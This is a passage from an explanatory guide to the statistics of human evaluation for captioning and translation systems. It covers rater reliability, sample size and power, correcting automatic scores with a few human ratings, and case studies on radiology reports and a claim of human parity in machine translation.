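The formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent. It also gives an upper limit for automatic scores. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) derives that limit for essay marks, but the argument is the same for captions. Each grade is the item's true quality T plus a random error, and Y is the average grade over the raters. A perfect automatic score would equal T. Because the errors are unrelated to T, its correlation with Y would be the standard deviation of T divided by that of Y, which is the square root of r_k. The table starts from a single-rater reliability of 0.4.

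| Raters | Reliability of their average | Highest correlation a perfect score can show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.84 | 0.92 |

An automatic score that reached 0.75 against three such raters would be close to the limit of what the test could show, but against eight raters it would still have visible room for improvement.

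These values are realistic. In *SCRIBE* (2026), a paper on brain-based models of meaning, single ratings had reliabilities of 0.400, 0.271 and 0.245 in three conditions, and averages of eight ratings had reliabilities of 0.72 to 0.84. Wong and Paritosh tested the formula on a well-known set of 353 word pairs, which 13 people had rated for similarity. The reliability was 0.590 for one rater and 0.950 for the average of all 13. They also collected two sets of ratings from new workers, with 13 workers per pair in each set, and the agreement between the two sets of averages was 0.940. The formula predicted the reliability of larger groups well from only two ratings per pair.

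Uto shows that an automatic score can correlate more strongly with a person's grades than a second person's grades do, because both people's grades contain errors and a perfect score has none. Researchers often treat the correlation between two people as the upper limit for a score, which is therefore too low. If single-rater reliability is 0.4, two raters correlate at 0.40 with each other. A fourth rater would correlate with the average of three others at √(0.4 × 0.67), or 0.52, while a perfect score would correlate with that average at 0.82. The correlation of 0.73 between human raters on Flickr 8K is a useful reference point for caption scores, but a score could exceed it without judging captions better than people do.

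*Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) estimates the limit for datasets in which some items have more ratings, or noisier ones, than others. The method needs at least three ratings per item and about 50 items. Cumlin applied it to 2,500 speech recordings, each rated for sound quality by five people, and compared the limit with the results of an automatic score.

| Recordings | Score's correlation with raters | Estimated limit |
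|---|---|---|
| All | 0.873 | 0.954 |
| Clean | 0.621 | 0.816 |
| With bursts of distortion | 0.392 | 0.701 |

The score looks much worse on clean recordings, but part of the drop comes from the ratings. Clean recordings probably sound much alike, so random error makes up more of the variation in their grades. The same would happen with captions from several good systems. On recordings with bursts of distortion, the score falls far short of even the lower limit, which means that much of the shortfall there comes from the score itself.

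Averages over more raters aren't always more reliable. Cumlin split the ratings for each clip of synthetic speech into two halves and correlated the halves' averages. In one set, with eight ratings per clip on a 1-to-5 scale, the correlation was 0.80. In another, with about 18 ratings per clip, it was only 0.28. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a single rating had a reliability of about 0.5 in the first set and 0.04 in the second.

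### One at a time or side by side

Many researchers believe that people compare two outputs more consistently than they grade one. The evidence from captions is weaker than it first looks.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Audio Captions Be Evaluated with Image Caption Metrics?*, tried both methods on written descriptions of sounds. Four people first graded 100 captions from 1 to 4 for how well they fitted the recording and for fluency. Fleiss' kappa was only 0.18 for recordings from the Clotho collection and 0.23 for those from AudioCaps, and the raters said they found the grading difficult. When four raters instead chose the better of two captions, or said they were unsure, kappa rose to 0.48 for Clotho and 0.33 for AudioCaps.

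The comparison isn't fair, though. In about one pair in seven, one of the captions described a different recording, which made the choice easy. Zhou and colleagues also removed pairs of very similar captions, on which raters would often have disagreed. And Fleiss' kappa counted near misses on the 1-to-4 scale as full disagreements. A weighted measure might have shown much better agreement on the same grades.

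Judging captions one at a time can give repeatable results if the question is simple and enough people answer it. In *Quality Estimation for Image Captions Based on Large-scale Human Evaluations*, Levinboim, Thapliyal and colleagues (2019) asked volunteers whether a caption was good for its picture and averaged about ten yes-or-no answers per caption. Four weeks later, a largely different group rated 509 of the captions again. The share of yes votes differed by 0.015 on average, so the second group was about as strict as the first. For 85% of the captions, the two shares were within 0.25 of each other.

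The scores of single captions were less steady. Their differences had a standard deviation of 0.212, or about two votes in ten. Most of that is chance, because each score rests on so few votes. If half of all possible volunteers would accept a caption, the scores from two independent groups of ten would differ with a standard deviation of 0.22, and if 80% would accept it, 0.18. The underlying opinion seems to have been stable, but ten yes-or-no answers measure it only roughly.

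Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, made a fairer comparison. The same three professional translators judged the same translations in three ways. They marked errors by the MQM rules in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations shown together, and simply chose the better of two. Song and colleagues converted the results to the same three outcomes (A is better, B is better or a tie) before calculating Krippendorff's alpha.

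| | Errors, one at a time | Errors, side by side | Choice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha, Chinese to English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| Alpha, English to German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |
| Ties, Chinese to English | 7.4% | 16.6% | 18.6% |
| Ties, English to German | 6.9% | 11.5% | 16.2% |

Choosing the better translation barely improved agreement. For German, marking errors side by side improved it more, but Song and colleagues acknowledge that neither method increased the experts' agreement significantly. They also collected the one-at-a-time marks a year before the rest, so the translators may have changed their habits in between.

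The clearest benefit of rating translations side by side was that each translator marked errors more consistently. A rater who sees two translations separately may mark a mistake in one and overlook the same mistake in the other. When the translators saw the translations separately, they marked shared errors in both only 27% of the time for Chinese to English and 45% for English to German. When they saw them side by side, they did so 68% and 79% of the time. This probably explains the additional ties, since two equally flawed translations now got equal marks.

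Song and colleagues estimate that choosing the better translation without marking errors costs about a third less than ordinary MQM. It gives less detail, however, and it ranked one pair of German systems in the opposite order from both forms of error marking, although the difference was not significant.

Another limitation of asking raters to choose between captions is that a new captioning system can win most of its comparisons even when both systems write captions that are unfit to publish. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) keeps the fixed scale but shows raters several translations together. Professional translators marked errors in English-to-Japanese translations and gave each translation a score from 0 to 100, with a written description for each range of scores. Some translations appeared twice, which showed how well the raters agreed with themselves.

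| Translations on screen | Seconds per translated passage | Average difference between two raters | Average difference from own earlier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 |

The raters worked 31% faster with three translations on screen than with one, and their scores differed from each other's by 3 points less, but they were no more consistent with themselves. A translation scored about half a point lower on average when it appeared beside stronger ones. Grouping translations at random spreads this effect over all the systems.

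In a smaller trial, Zouhar and colleagues showed only one translation at a time and compared the older ESA instructions with their own, which had a tutorial and clearer descriptions of the scores. The difference between raters fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points. Better instructions helped about as much as showing three translations together, although they made the work slightly slower. A developer with two captioning systems can do both by showing the two captions beside the picture and having the raters grade each on a well-described scale.

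### Agreement is not correctness

Raters can agree and still be wrong about what the researcher wants to know. Suppose a panel of sighted people grades captions meant for blind readers, and all of them undervalue the same kinds of detail. Each grade has three parts: the caption's true usefulness, an error the whole panel shares, and the rater's own random error. In this example, their variances are 1, 1 and 3.

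An agreement statistic can't separate the shared error from true usefulness, because both make the raters' grades rise and fall together. The single-rater reliability is (1 + 1) / (1 + 1 + 3) = 0.4, and the average of three raters has a reliability of 0.67, the same values as for the panel in the earlier table. But this panel's average grade correlates at only 0.58 with true usefulness, and adding more similar raters would not raise that correlation above 0.71.

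The effect on automatic scores is worse. A score that measured true usefulness perfectly would correlate at 0.58 with this panel, while a score with the same blind spot as the raters could reach 0.82. A developer who chose the score that agreed better with the panel would therefore choose the one with the blind spot.

The wording of the question can also cause such an error. Levinboim and colleagues point out that "Person in a sport event" may be a correct caption but gives a blind reader little help. "Ice hockey player celebrates his goal against sports team" is much more useful. Volunteers asked only whether a caption is good might rate the two alike, and do so very consistently. Levinboim and colleagues therefore had trained raters judge correctness and helpfulness separately for a further set of pictures.

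Agreement also means little if the raters did not work independently. In *THumB*, where the second rater saw the first rater's grades, the kappas were above 0.8. If two raters working alone used five grades equally often and agreed on 60% of the captions, kappa would be 0.5. If the second rater instead saw the first one's grades and accepted half of those they would otherwise have disagreed with, agreement would rise to 80% and kappa to 0.75, without either rater judging the captions any better.

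Overlapping data can have a similar effect. Cumlin describes a common check that compares the average of half the raters with an average that includes their ratings. On the synthetic speech with about 18 ratings per clip, this check gave a reliability of 0.72, while two separate groups of raters correlated at only 0.30.

In *LQM*, a study of translation between English and Arabic dialects, Magdy, Alwajih and colleagues (2026) had pairs of annotators label about 40% of the data in live sessions "with full agreement". Single annotators labelled the rest. Discussion can produce better labels, but because the procedure required the pairs to agree, their agreement isn't evidence that the labels are reliable.

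Magdy and colleagues also calculated agreement on 377 items that two people had annotated. The F1 score was 0.82 if two marks only had to overlap, but 0.44 if they had to cover exactly the same words. For overlapping marks, kappa was 0.68 for the broad type of error and 0.43 for its severity. Those kappas exclude errors that only one person marked, so they overstate how similar the two sets of annotations were.

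### Noise or taste

Raters who disagree may all be doing their job well. Suppose half a panel wants short captions and the other half wants detail. The first group gives a long caption 2 out of 5 and the second gives it 5. The average, 3.5, matches neither group's opinion, and adding more raters would only make it more precise. James recommends reporting the spread of grades as well as the level of agreement, and checking whether the disagreement follows a pattern. In one study that James cites, people from different countries differed widely in what they labelled as hate speech in English.

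Having people rate some items twice helps separate noise from stable differences between raters. If raters can't reproduce their own scores, the problem is noise, and clearer instructions or more ratings should help. If they reproduce their own scores but differ from one another, they are applying different standards. In Zouhar and colleagues' study, raters who saw one translation at a time differed by 9.7 points from their own earlier scores and by 20.0 points from another person's. So noise alone does not explain the disagreement, though the raters may have remembered some of their earlier scores.

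Some of these stable differences are only differences in strictness, which the researcher can remove by subtracting each rater's average grade. The rest may be differences in taste. More training can remove those only by teaching all the raters to prefer the same thing, which will raise agreement whether or not readers share that preference.

### How high is high enough?

Researchers use several rules of thumb to judge agreement. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls a kappa above 0.6 acceptable and one above 0.8 strong. *Cross-lingual Opinions and Emotions Mining in Comparable Documents* (2025) cites Krippendorff's 1980 advice to discard results below 0.67, and researchers apply nearly the same limit, 0.667, to alpha. Medical researchers often want an ICC above 0.75. James notes that not everyone accepts these limits and that critics consider them too rigid for subjective tasks.

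Whether agreement meets a fixed limit depends partly on which measure the researcher chose. Agreement on the five captions graded earlier fails with ordinary kappa (0) and linear weights (0.5) but passes with quadratic weights (0.8). The result also depends on the mix of items, since two equally skilled raters would fail on the mostly good batch and pass on the mixed one.

An estimate of kappa can be very uncertain. The usual large-sample formula gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.65 for the mostly good batch's kappa of 0.29. That interval includes both chance-level agreement and values that would count as acceptable in some guides. For the mixed batch, the interval runs from 0.73 to 0.95.

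The limit also differs between one rater and the average of several. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a single-rater reliability of only 0.2 rises to 0.67 for the average of eight such raters. Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting both figures, because the reliability of one rater shows how well the rating process works, and the reliability of the average shows how far one can trust the published grades.

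How much agreement is needed depends on the decision. A publisher who uses the grades to reject single captions needs high agreement on each of them. Much lower agreement can be enough to rank systems, because errors on single outputs partly cancel. All the alphas in Song and colleagues' study were below 0.36, far short of 0.667, yet the three rating methods put nine of the ten pairs of systems in the same order.

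## How much a small sample can settle

When a panel grades two systems, the average scores almost always differ a little, even if the systems are equally good. Before acting on a gap, a developer needs to know how large a gap chance alone could produce. That depends on how many outputs and raters there are, and adding outputs cannot fully make up for having too few raters.

### Three sources of error

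Suppose k raters each grade two systems' captions for the same n photographs. For every rater and photograph, the developer subtracts the old system's grade from the new one's, then averages all the differences. This average can differ from the true gap between the systems for three reasons. The new system may do better on some kinds of photograph than on others, and the sample may contain too many of one kind. A rater may consistently favour one system, for example because they like its longer captions. Any remaining error is one-off, such as a rater overlooking a wrong colour.

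If σ_items, σ_raters and σ_rest are the standard deviations of these three effects on the difference, then

variance of the average difference = σ_items² / n + σ_raters² / k + σ_rest² / (nk)

Adding photographs shrinks the first and third terms, but only adding raters shrinks the second. There is no term for strictness because it cancels out in the difference.

### Fifty photographs and three raters

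As an illustration, take a 5-point scale and invented but plausible standard deviations of 0.8 for items, 0.15 for raters' leanings and 1.0 for the rest. With 50 photographs and three raters, the variance is

0.64/50 + 0.0225/3 + 1/150 = 0.0128 + 0.0075 + 0.0067 = 0.027

The standard error is the square root of this, 0.16, and the 95% interval extends about 0.32 points on either side of the measured gap. If the new system leads by 0.25 points, the interval runs from −0.07 to 0.57, so the panel has not settled which system is better.

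Statistical power is the chance that a test finds a real gap significant. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%, which requires a true gap of about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.46 points in this example.

| Raters | Photographs | Grades per system | 95% interval | Gap detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 150 | ±0.32 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 100 | 300 | ±0.26 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 500 | 1,500 | ±0.19 | 0.27 |
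| 10 | 50 | 500 | ±0.26 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | ±0.19 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 500 | 5,000 | ±0.12 | 0.17 |

With three raters, using ten times as many photographs narrows the interval only from ±0.32 to ±0.19, and an unlimited number would still leave it at ±0.17. Ten raters with 100 photographs give about as narrow an interval as three raters with 500, and need a third fewer grades.

The intervals in the rows for three raters are too narrow because they were calculated as if the spread of raters' leanings were known. In practice, the developer has to estimate that spread from three people, who may happen to lean the same way. Satterthwaite's approximation, a standard correction for this, typically widens the interval to about ±0.39 with 50 photographs and ±0.33 with 500.

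A small sample is enough to detect large gaps. In Zouhar and Kocmi's trial of their rating tool, ten people judged 540 translations by three systems, partly in the new tool and partly in an older one, with different documents in each. The systems averaged 95, 69 and 33 points out of 100 in the new tool and 92, 65 and 34 in the old one. No 95% interval extended more than 6 points either side of the average, so the sample was large enough to rank these three systems.

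### Same photographs, different raters

The formula assumes that both systems caption the same photographs. A crowded street is harder to describe than a cat on a sofa, but if both systems describe the street, its difficulty largely cancels in the difference between their scores. If the quality of each system's captions in the example has a standard deviation of 1 across photographs, giving the systems different photographs would raise the item term from 0.64/50 to 2/50 and widen the interval from ±0.32 to ±0.46.

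In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) measured this effect on six sets of rated translations from WMT. Using different source texts for the two systems raised the variance of the gap by an average of 128% to 181% on the three sets from 2022, by 16% and 18% on the two from 2023, and by 56% on the one from 2024. An increase of 128% means the panel needs 2.28 times as many ratings for the same precision.

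Sharing the photographs does not reduce the effect of the raters' leanings, and the usual way of calculating an interval ignores them. A program that resamples the photographs but keeps the same three raters would report about ±0.27 for 50 photographs and ±0.09 for 500, instead of ±0.32 and ±0.19. Such an interval shows how much the gap might change if the same people graded other photographs, but not if other people did the grading. The 90% intervals in *THumB*, at most 0.05 points either side, allow little for the chance that four other raters would have had different leanings.

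The developer can at least publish the difference between the scores each rater gave the two systems. If one rater favours the old system and two favour the new one, readers should be cautious regardless of the interval. Even unanimity is weak evidence, since three raters choosing at random will all favour the same system one time in four.

### Averages of ordered grades

The calculation also assumes that the step from 2 to 3 is worth as much as the step from 4 to 5, but a fixed scale guarantees only the order of the grades. Suppose system A gets a 4 for each of 100 captions, while system B gets 70 fives and 30 twos. B has the higher average, 4.1 to 4.0. But if a 2 means a major error, the developer may think it is worth no more than a 1, which would lower B's average to 3.8 and put A ahead. A larger sample would not resolve this, because the result depends on how much each grade is worth.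 The developer should therefore publish how often each system got each grade.

The intervals above assume that the average follows a bell curve, which may be a poor approximation when there are few items and most of them get the top grade. A permutation test avoids that assumption. A program goes through the photographs, swapping the two systems' grades on each one with a 50% chance, and then recalculates the gap between the systems. It repeats this perhaps a thousand times and counts how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one. If that happens in fewer than 5% of the rounds, researchers usually call the gap significant. The test still treats the numbers on the scale as if they were measurements, and if it shuffles only photographs, it still ignores the raters' leanings.

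### How large human evaluations usually are

Most published human evaluations are small. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) collected 117 comparisons between a new system and its best competitor from 41 papers at EMNLP 2019, a large language-processing conference. Of the experiments, 69% used 100 items or fewer and only 18% used more than 200. The most common design had three ratings per item, but the papers did not report this number for 34% of the experiments.

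Card and colleagues then simulated evaluations of different sizes, using realistic amounts of variation from several large sets of ratings. They let the simulated raters differ in strictness and in how they responded to each system, because treating all raters as identical could overstate the power. With the variation typical of most of those sets, three raters and 100 items had too little power unless the gap was at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 points on a 5-point scale. Even in a set with unusually little variation, reliably detecting a gap of 0.05 (0.2 points on a 5-point scale) with 100 items required at least ten ratings per item. In the invented example above, three raters and 100 photographs can detect a gap of 0.37, but with most real data the gap would have to be larger.

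A low-powered study can miss real improvements, exaggerate the ones it detects, or favour the worse system. In the example with 50 photographs and three raters, suppose the new system is truly 0.2 points better. The panel finds a significant difference only 23% of the time. The measured gap has to exceed 0.32 to be significant, so every significant result in the right direction exaggerates the improvement. The average gap in those results is 0.42, about double the true one. If the true gap is only 0.05, roughly one significant result in five favours the worse system.

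These errors enter the literature when researchers publish mainly significant results. Card and colleagues looked for signs of this and found that smaller studies reported slightly larger gaps, but the trend was weak enough to be due to chance. They recommend calculating statistical power before collecting ratings. A developer can do this by guessing the smallest gap that would matter, taking standard deviations from a trial round, and trying different numbers of raters and items in the formula.

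Automatic scores need large samples too, although scoring extra items takes almost no effort. Card and colleagues estimate that a typical test set of 2,000 sentences gives about 75% power to detect a difference of 1 BLEU point.

### Ranking ten translations

Ranking many systems takes far more ratings than comparing two. Freitag and colleagues used their MQM data on ten translations of the same texts to estimate how many ratings are needed. They simulated smaller rating projects and compared each resulting ranking with the one from the full data. In each simulation, every system was rated on the same sentences, with three consecutive sentences per document and one rating per translated sentence. They looked for the smallest project with an expected Kendall correlation of at least 0.9. At 0.9, about two of the 45 pairs of systems are in the wrong order.

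English to German needed 951 ratings per system, and Chinese to English needed 3,720. The Chinese test set has only 2,000 sentences, so collecting 3,720 ratings per system would require more text than WMT supplied. Zouhar and Kocmi's raters took two minutes per translation with a simpler method. At that rate, one person would need about 32 hours per system to complete 951 ratings.

Chinese to English is harder partly because several systems were almost tied. WeChat, Tencent and OPPO had 5.13, 5.19 and 5.20 error points, and separating systems that close takes many ratings. The error points also vary more from sentence to sentence. Translators classed 47% of the errors they marked in that language pair as major, at five points each, compared with 12% for English to German. The simulation's target was only the ranking by six particular translators, so it doesn't show how many ratings would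 be enough to predict how six others would rank the systems.

For a fixed budget of 900 ratings, the simulated rankings were more accurate when each document contributed only three sentences. Sentences from one document tend to be hard or easy together, so the tenth sentence adds less information than the first sentence of a new document. The usual formula for the effective sample size is

effective number = number of ratings / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

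where m is the number of sentences per document and r is the correlation between sentences from the same document. If r were 0.1, 900 ratings would be worth 750 independent ones at three sentences per document, but only 450 at eleven, the average length of the English documents. For captions, the equivalent is to avoid taking many photographs from the same album or many clips from the same film.

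A developer who only wants to find the best system can collect more ratings for some systems than for others. Zouhar and Kocmi's tool has an option to collect more for the systems that are leading so far. This finds the best system sooner, but the averages of the weaker systems remain uncertain.

### No serious errors in fifty captions

A developer may care less about the average than about rare, serious faults, such as a caption that describes a red traffic light as green. If the panel finds none in 50 captions, the system may still make such errors fairly often. With a true error rate of p, the chance of seeing none in n independent captions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

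(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p = 5.8%

The usual shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of items, gives 6%. To rule out a rate above 1%, the panel would have to check 299 captions without finding an error, and for 0.1% it would have to check nearly 3,000.

The 5.8% figure assumes that the raters catch every serious error. In *Beyond Prompts*, one professional linguist found only 65% of the serious errors that other linguists had marked. If a single rater with that detection rate found no serious errors in 50 captions, the true rate could still be as high as about 9%. More raters per caption can bring this limit back towards 5.8%, but only more captions can bring it below that.

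Rare errors also make averages from small samples erratic. Freitag and colleagues' scheme gives 25 penalty points to each sentence too garbled to analyse. These sentences added 0.083 points to the average for machine translation from English to German, so about one sentence in 300 was this bad. Most samples of 50 sentences would contain none and would make a system look slightly too good. About 15% would contain at least one, and a single one adds half a point to the sample's average, more than the gap between the best and third-best machines in that test.

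### Correcting a cheap score with a few ratings

A developer can also use a few human ratings to correct the bias of an automatic score. Suppose a model judge gives 2,000 captions an average grade of 3.9. On another 100 captions drawn at random from the same system, the judge's average is 3.8 and the panel's is 3.5. The judge therefore grades about 0.3 points too high, and the corrected average is 3.9 − 0.3 = 3.6.

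corrected average = average score on the unrated items + average of (human grade − score) on the rated items

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the interval for this estimate. With n rated items and N unrated ones, it is

corrected average ± 1.96 × √( σ_d² / n + σ_s² / N )

where σ_d is the standard deviation of the human grade minus the score, and σ_s is that of the score. Because N is large, the width depends mostly on σ_d. A judge that is always exactly 0.3 points too generous has a σ_d of zero, and a few ratings would be enough to correct it completely. An erratic judge has a large σ_d, and the interval can become wider than with the human grades alone.

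*PPI++* (2023) solves that problem with an adjustable weight, λ:

corrected average = average human grade + λ × (average score on the unrated items − average score on the rated items)

At λ = 1, this is the same as the first formula, and at λ = 0 the score has no effect. The program estimates the best λ from the rated items. The table shows the 95% intervals for the example if human grades and scores both have a standard deviation of 1.

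| Correlation between score and human grade | Human grades only | λ = 1 | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | ±0.20 | ±0.13 | ±0.12 |
| 0.4 | ±0.20 | ±0.22 | ±0.18 |

A similar correction exists for yes-or-no judgements. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of the captions that people accept and 30% of those that people reject. If it accepts 72% of all captions, people would accept 70%, because 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that a judge with this correction can give a less variable estimate than human ratings alone. The advantage is largest when about half the outputs are acceptable, so the method helps less when errors are rare.

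Uncorrected automatic scores can make estimates look much more precise than they are. Gao and colleagues calculated 95% intervals for the gaps between translation systems using only scores from GEMBA, a prompted language model. The intervals were very narrow, but only about 30% of them contained the gap that people had found on the full data. When they added a small sample of human ratings, close to 95% of the intervals contained that gap, and the intervals were still narrower than those from the human ratings alone.

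### Why the saving is usually modest

If the unrated items far outnumber the rated ones, the share of human ratings that the best weight saves is simple to calculate:

saving ≈ (correlation between score and human grade)²

If automatic scores have a correlation of 0.3 with human ratings, a study needs 9% fewer human ratings, and a correlation of 0.5 raises the reduction to 25%. Halving the number of ratings requires a correlation of 0.71.

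When comparing two systems, the correlation that matters is between the difference in their automatic scores and the difference in their human grades. The developer calculates both differences for each source text, then checks whether they rise and fall together across the texts. Gao and colleagues calculated the resulting saving for about 30 automatic scores on each set of translations.

| Translations | Best score | Saving with the best score | Saving with BLEU |
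|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 English–German | MetricX | 15.5% | 1.3% |
| 2022 English–Russian | MetricX | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| 2022 Chinese–English | COMET-22 | 9.3% | 0.5% |
| 2023 English–Chinese | CometKiwi | 18.6% | 0.3% |
| 2023 Japanese–English | CometKiwi-XXL | 10.1% | 1.6% |

So a panel that would otherwise need 100 ratings still needs at least 81, even with the best score in the table. A score can rank whole systems almost perfectly and still barely reduce the number of ratings needed. On the Chinese–English set, one version of MetricX had a system-level Pearson correlation of 0.984 with the human grades but reduced the number of ratings by only 6.4%. This is because the correction benefits from a score only to the extent that it matches human ratings on individual items. Using the score alone gives far more precision, but is safe only if the score's bias is about the same for both systems.

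The score also helps less when systems are compared on the same texts. Much of a score's predictive power comes from tracking how hard each text is, and subtracting one system's result from the other's on the same text already removes that effect. On the Chinese–English set, the average correlation was 0.34 for single translations but 0.17 for differences. Using the same texts is still the better design, because it removes more variation than the score could.

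Noise in the human ratings limits the saving further. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, worked out by how much. Let γ be the variance between raters on the same output, divided by the variance in true quality between outputs, and let ρ be the correlation between the score and the true quality. Human grading alone then needs more judgements than the combined method by a factor of

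(1 + γ) / (1 − ρ² + γ)

For overall grades of news summaries, γ was 1.00. At that level, a score with a correlation of 0.5 reduces the number of judgements needed by only an eighth. Even a perfect score would at most halve it, because a score can predict how good an output is but not how generously a particular rater will grade it.

In tests on summaries and on answers to questions, Chaganty and colleagues saved only 7% to 13% of the judgements. They also proved that no other unbiased method using the same score can do better in the worst case, so the remaining options are better scores and less noisy ratings. To make ratings less noisy, they asked people to correct a summary instead of grading it and measured how much had changed. This reduced γ from 1.00 to 0.36, but a corrected summary cost about $0.40 and a graded one $0.15. By these figures, correcting would still cost more than grading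 for the same relative precision.

Very small samples cause another problem, because the program has to estimate the weight and the margin of error from the rated items. Gao and colleagues simulated two equally good systems with 20 rated items and 800 unrated ones. The standard test wrongly found a difference in 7% to 12% of the simulations, instead of the intended 5%. A permutation test adapted to the combined method stayed at about 5%.

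The correction also cannot remove the raters' shared leanings. In the example with 50 photographs and three raters, an automatic score can reduce only the first of the three terms in the variance. A score with a correlation of 0.5 with the true differences would narrow the interval from ±0.32 to ±0.30, and a perfect one would narrow it to ±0.23. Adding two raters without using a score would narrow it to ±0.29.

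## Where spot-checks help and where they mislead

A few raters and a small sample can settle some questions. One confirmed example proves that a system makes a certain kind of error, and 50 captions are enough to reveal a large gap in quality. Showing that two systems are equally good, or that a system almost never makes a dangerous mistake, takes far more evidence.

| Question | Is a spot-check enough? | Reason |
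|---|---|---|
| What kinds of error does the system make? | yes, for common errors | each confirmed error is evidence by itself |
| Is a large gain in an automatic score visible to readers? | usually | the gap is larger than the sampling error |
| Does a score work in a new field? | for a first answer | experts in that field can check the score directly |
| Which of two similar systems is better? | rarely | chance and the raters' leanings can outweigh the gap |
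| Is the output as good as a professional's? | rarely | the answer depends on the raters, the texts and the professional |
| Is a serious error rarer than one in 100? | no | a rate of nearly 6% could still produce 50 outputs without one |

### Six radiologists and 200 reports

A radiology report is a kind of caption in which a doctor describes what an X-ray or scan shows. Developers of systems that write these reports borrowed BLEU and similar scores from translation, although a missing "no" matters more in a diagnosis than in an ordinary photo caption. *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset* (Yu, Endo and colleagues, 2023) describes a small panel that checked whether four automatic scores work for radiology reports.

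The researchers drew 50 cases at random from MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of chest X-rays with their reports. For each case, they used each of four scores to find the report in the rest of the collection that came closest to the true one. The scores were BLEU, BERTScore and two medical ones, CheXbert similarity and RadGraph F1. CheXbert similarity compares two reports on 14 conditions. RadGraph F1, which the researchers had proposed, compares the findings, the body parts and the relations between them.

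Six radiologists then read the 200 selected reports beside the true ones. They counted errors in six categories, such as false findings, missed findings and wrong locations, and separated clinically significant errors from insignificant ones. They read the reports in random order and did not know which score had selected each one.

In the counts by category, reports selected using BLEU contained 0.81 false findings on average, compared with 0.48 for BERTScore and 0.43 for RadGraph F1. This difference was statistically significant, so 50 cases were enough to show that BLEU is poor at catching false findings.

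The panel could not rank the four scores. Their Kendall correlations with the total error counts ranged only from 0.457 to 0.500, and the usual formula gives each an uncertainty of about 0.09 either way. BERTScore came first in the original analysis, but the later review *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* lists RadGraph F1 as the single score closest to radiologists' judgements.

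The study also provides little evidence about how well AI systems write reports, because radiologists had written all 200 reports it used, for other patients. Harvard Medical School's *How Good Is That AI-Penned Radiology Report?* nevertheless describes them as AI-generated. Yu and colleagues warn that the selected reports are relatively good and may not represent worse ones.

### What other researchers found in the counts

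Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026), in *RadRef*, reanalysed the same error counts. The original correlations were calculated across all 200 reports, so a score's correlation rose if it separated complicated cases from simple ones. Longer reports offer more chances for error, and report length alone had a correlation of 0.546 with the error count, higher than any of the four scores.

Schwartz and colleagues therefore compared only reports selected for the same X-ray. The last column below shows how often each score ranked the report with fewer errors higher, counting only false and missed findings. RadRef, their own score, uses a vision-language model to compare a report with the X-ray. CRIMSON uses a language model to find errors and weight them by severity.

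| Score | Kendall's τ, all 200 reports | Better report picked, same X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.500 | 57.5% |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.463 | 65.3% |
| BLEU | 0.459 | 45.1% |
| CheXbert similarity | 0.457 | 57.3% |
| RadRef | – | 73.1% |
| CRIMSON | – | 76.9% |

BLEU did no better than guessing, but this test is unusually hard for it because half the pairs for each X-ray include the report selected using BLEU. In *RadEval* (2025), which compared reports on the same case in a different set of expert ratings, BLEU was among the three scores that best tracked clinically significant errors. *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026) describes a set of this kind, with three model-written reports for each of 208 cases. The panel's warning about false findings is therefore useful, but these 50 cases don't show that BLEU is worthless for model-written reports.

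The counts have two further limits. *ReEvalMed* (2025) points out that the radiologists recorded how many errors were significant but not why, so other researchers can't check or imitate their reasoning. The radiologists also compared each report with the true report, not with the X-ray, so they wouldn't have counted an error if both reports missed the same tumour.

That gap was one reason for building RadRef. Schwartz and colleagues tested it on 100 further cases, each with one model-written and one radiologist-written report, and had two radiologists mark errors independently. When reports on the same X-ray were ranked by missed findings, RadRef had a Kendall correlation of 0.295 with the radiologists, compared with 0.386 between the two radiologists.

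### The claim of human parity

A much larger evaluation produced a more doubtful result. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) reported that a Microsoft system translated news as well as professional translators. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores people gave the two sets of translations. A system can meet this definition because it translates well or because the evaluation is too weak to detect its faults.

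Bilingual crowd workers saw a Chinese sentence and one English translation, and graded from 0 to 100 how accurately the translation conveyed the sentence's meaning. The best Microsoft system averaged 69.0 and a newly commissioned human translation averaged 68.5, with at least 1,827 grades for each. The official WMT human translation of the same text averaged 62.1.

Hassan and colleagues mixed in deliberately damaged translations to catch careless raters, repeated the evaluation on three other samples of sentences, and collected and published at least 25,200 grades. But every round used the same type of rater, showed sentences in isolation and drew on the same test set, so repeating the evaluation could not reveal a problem with any of these choices.

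### Original language and expertise

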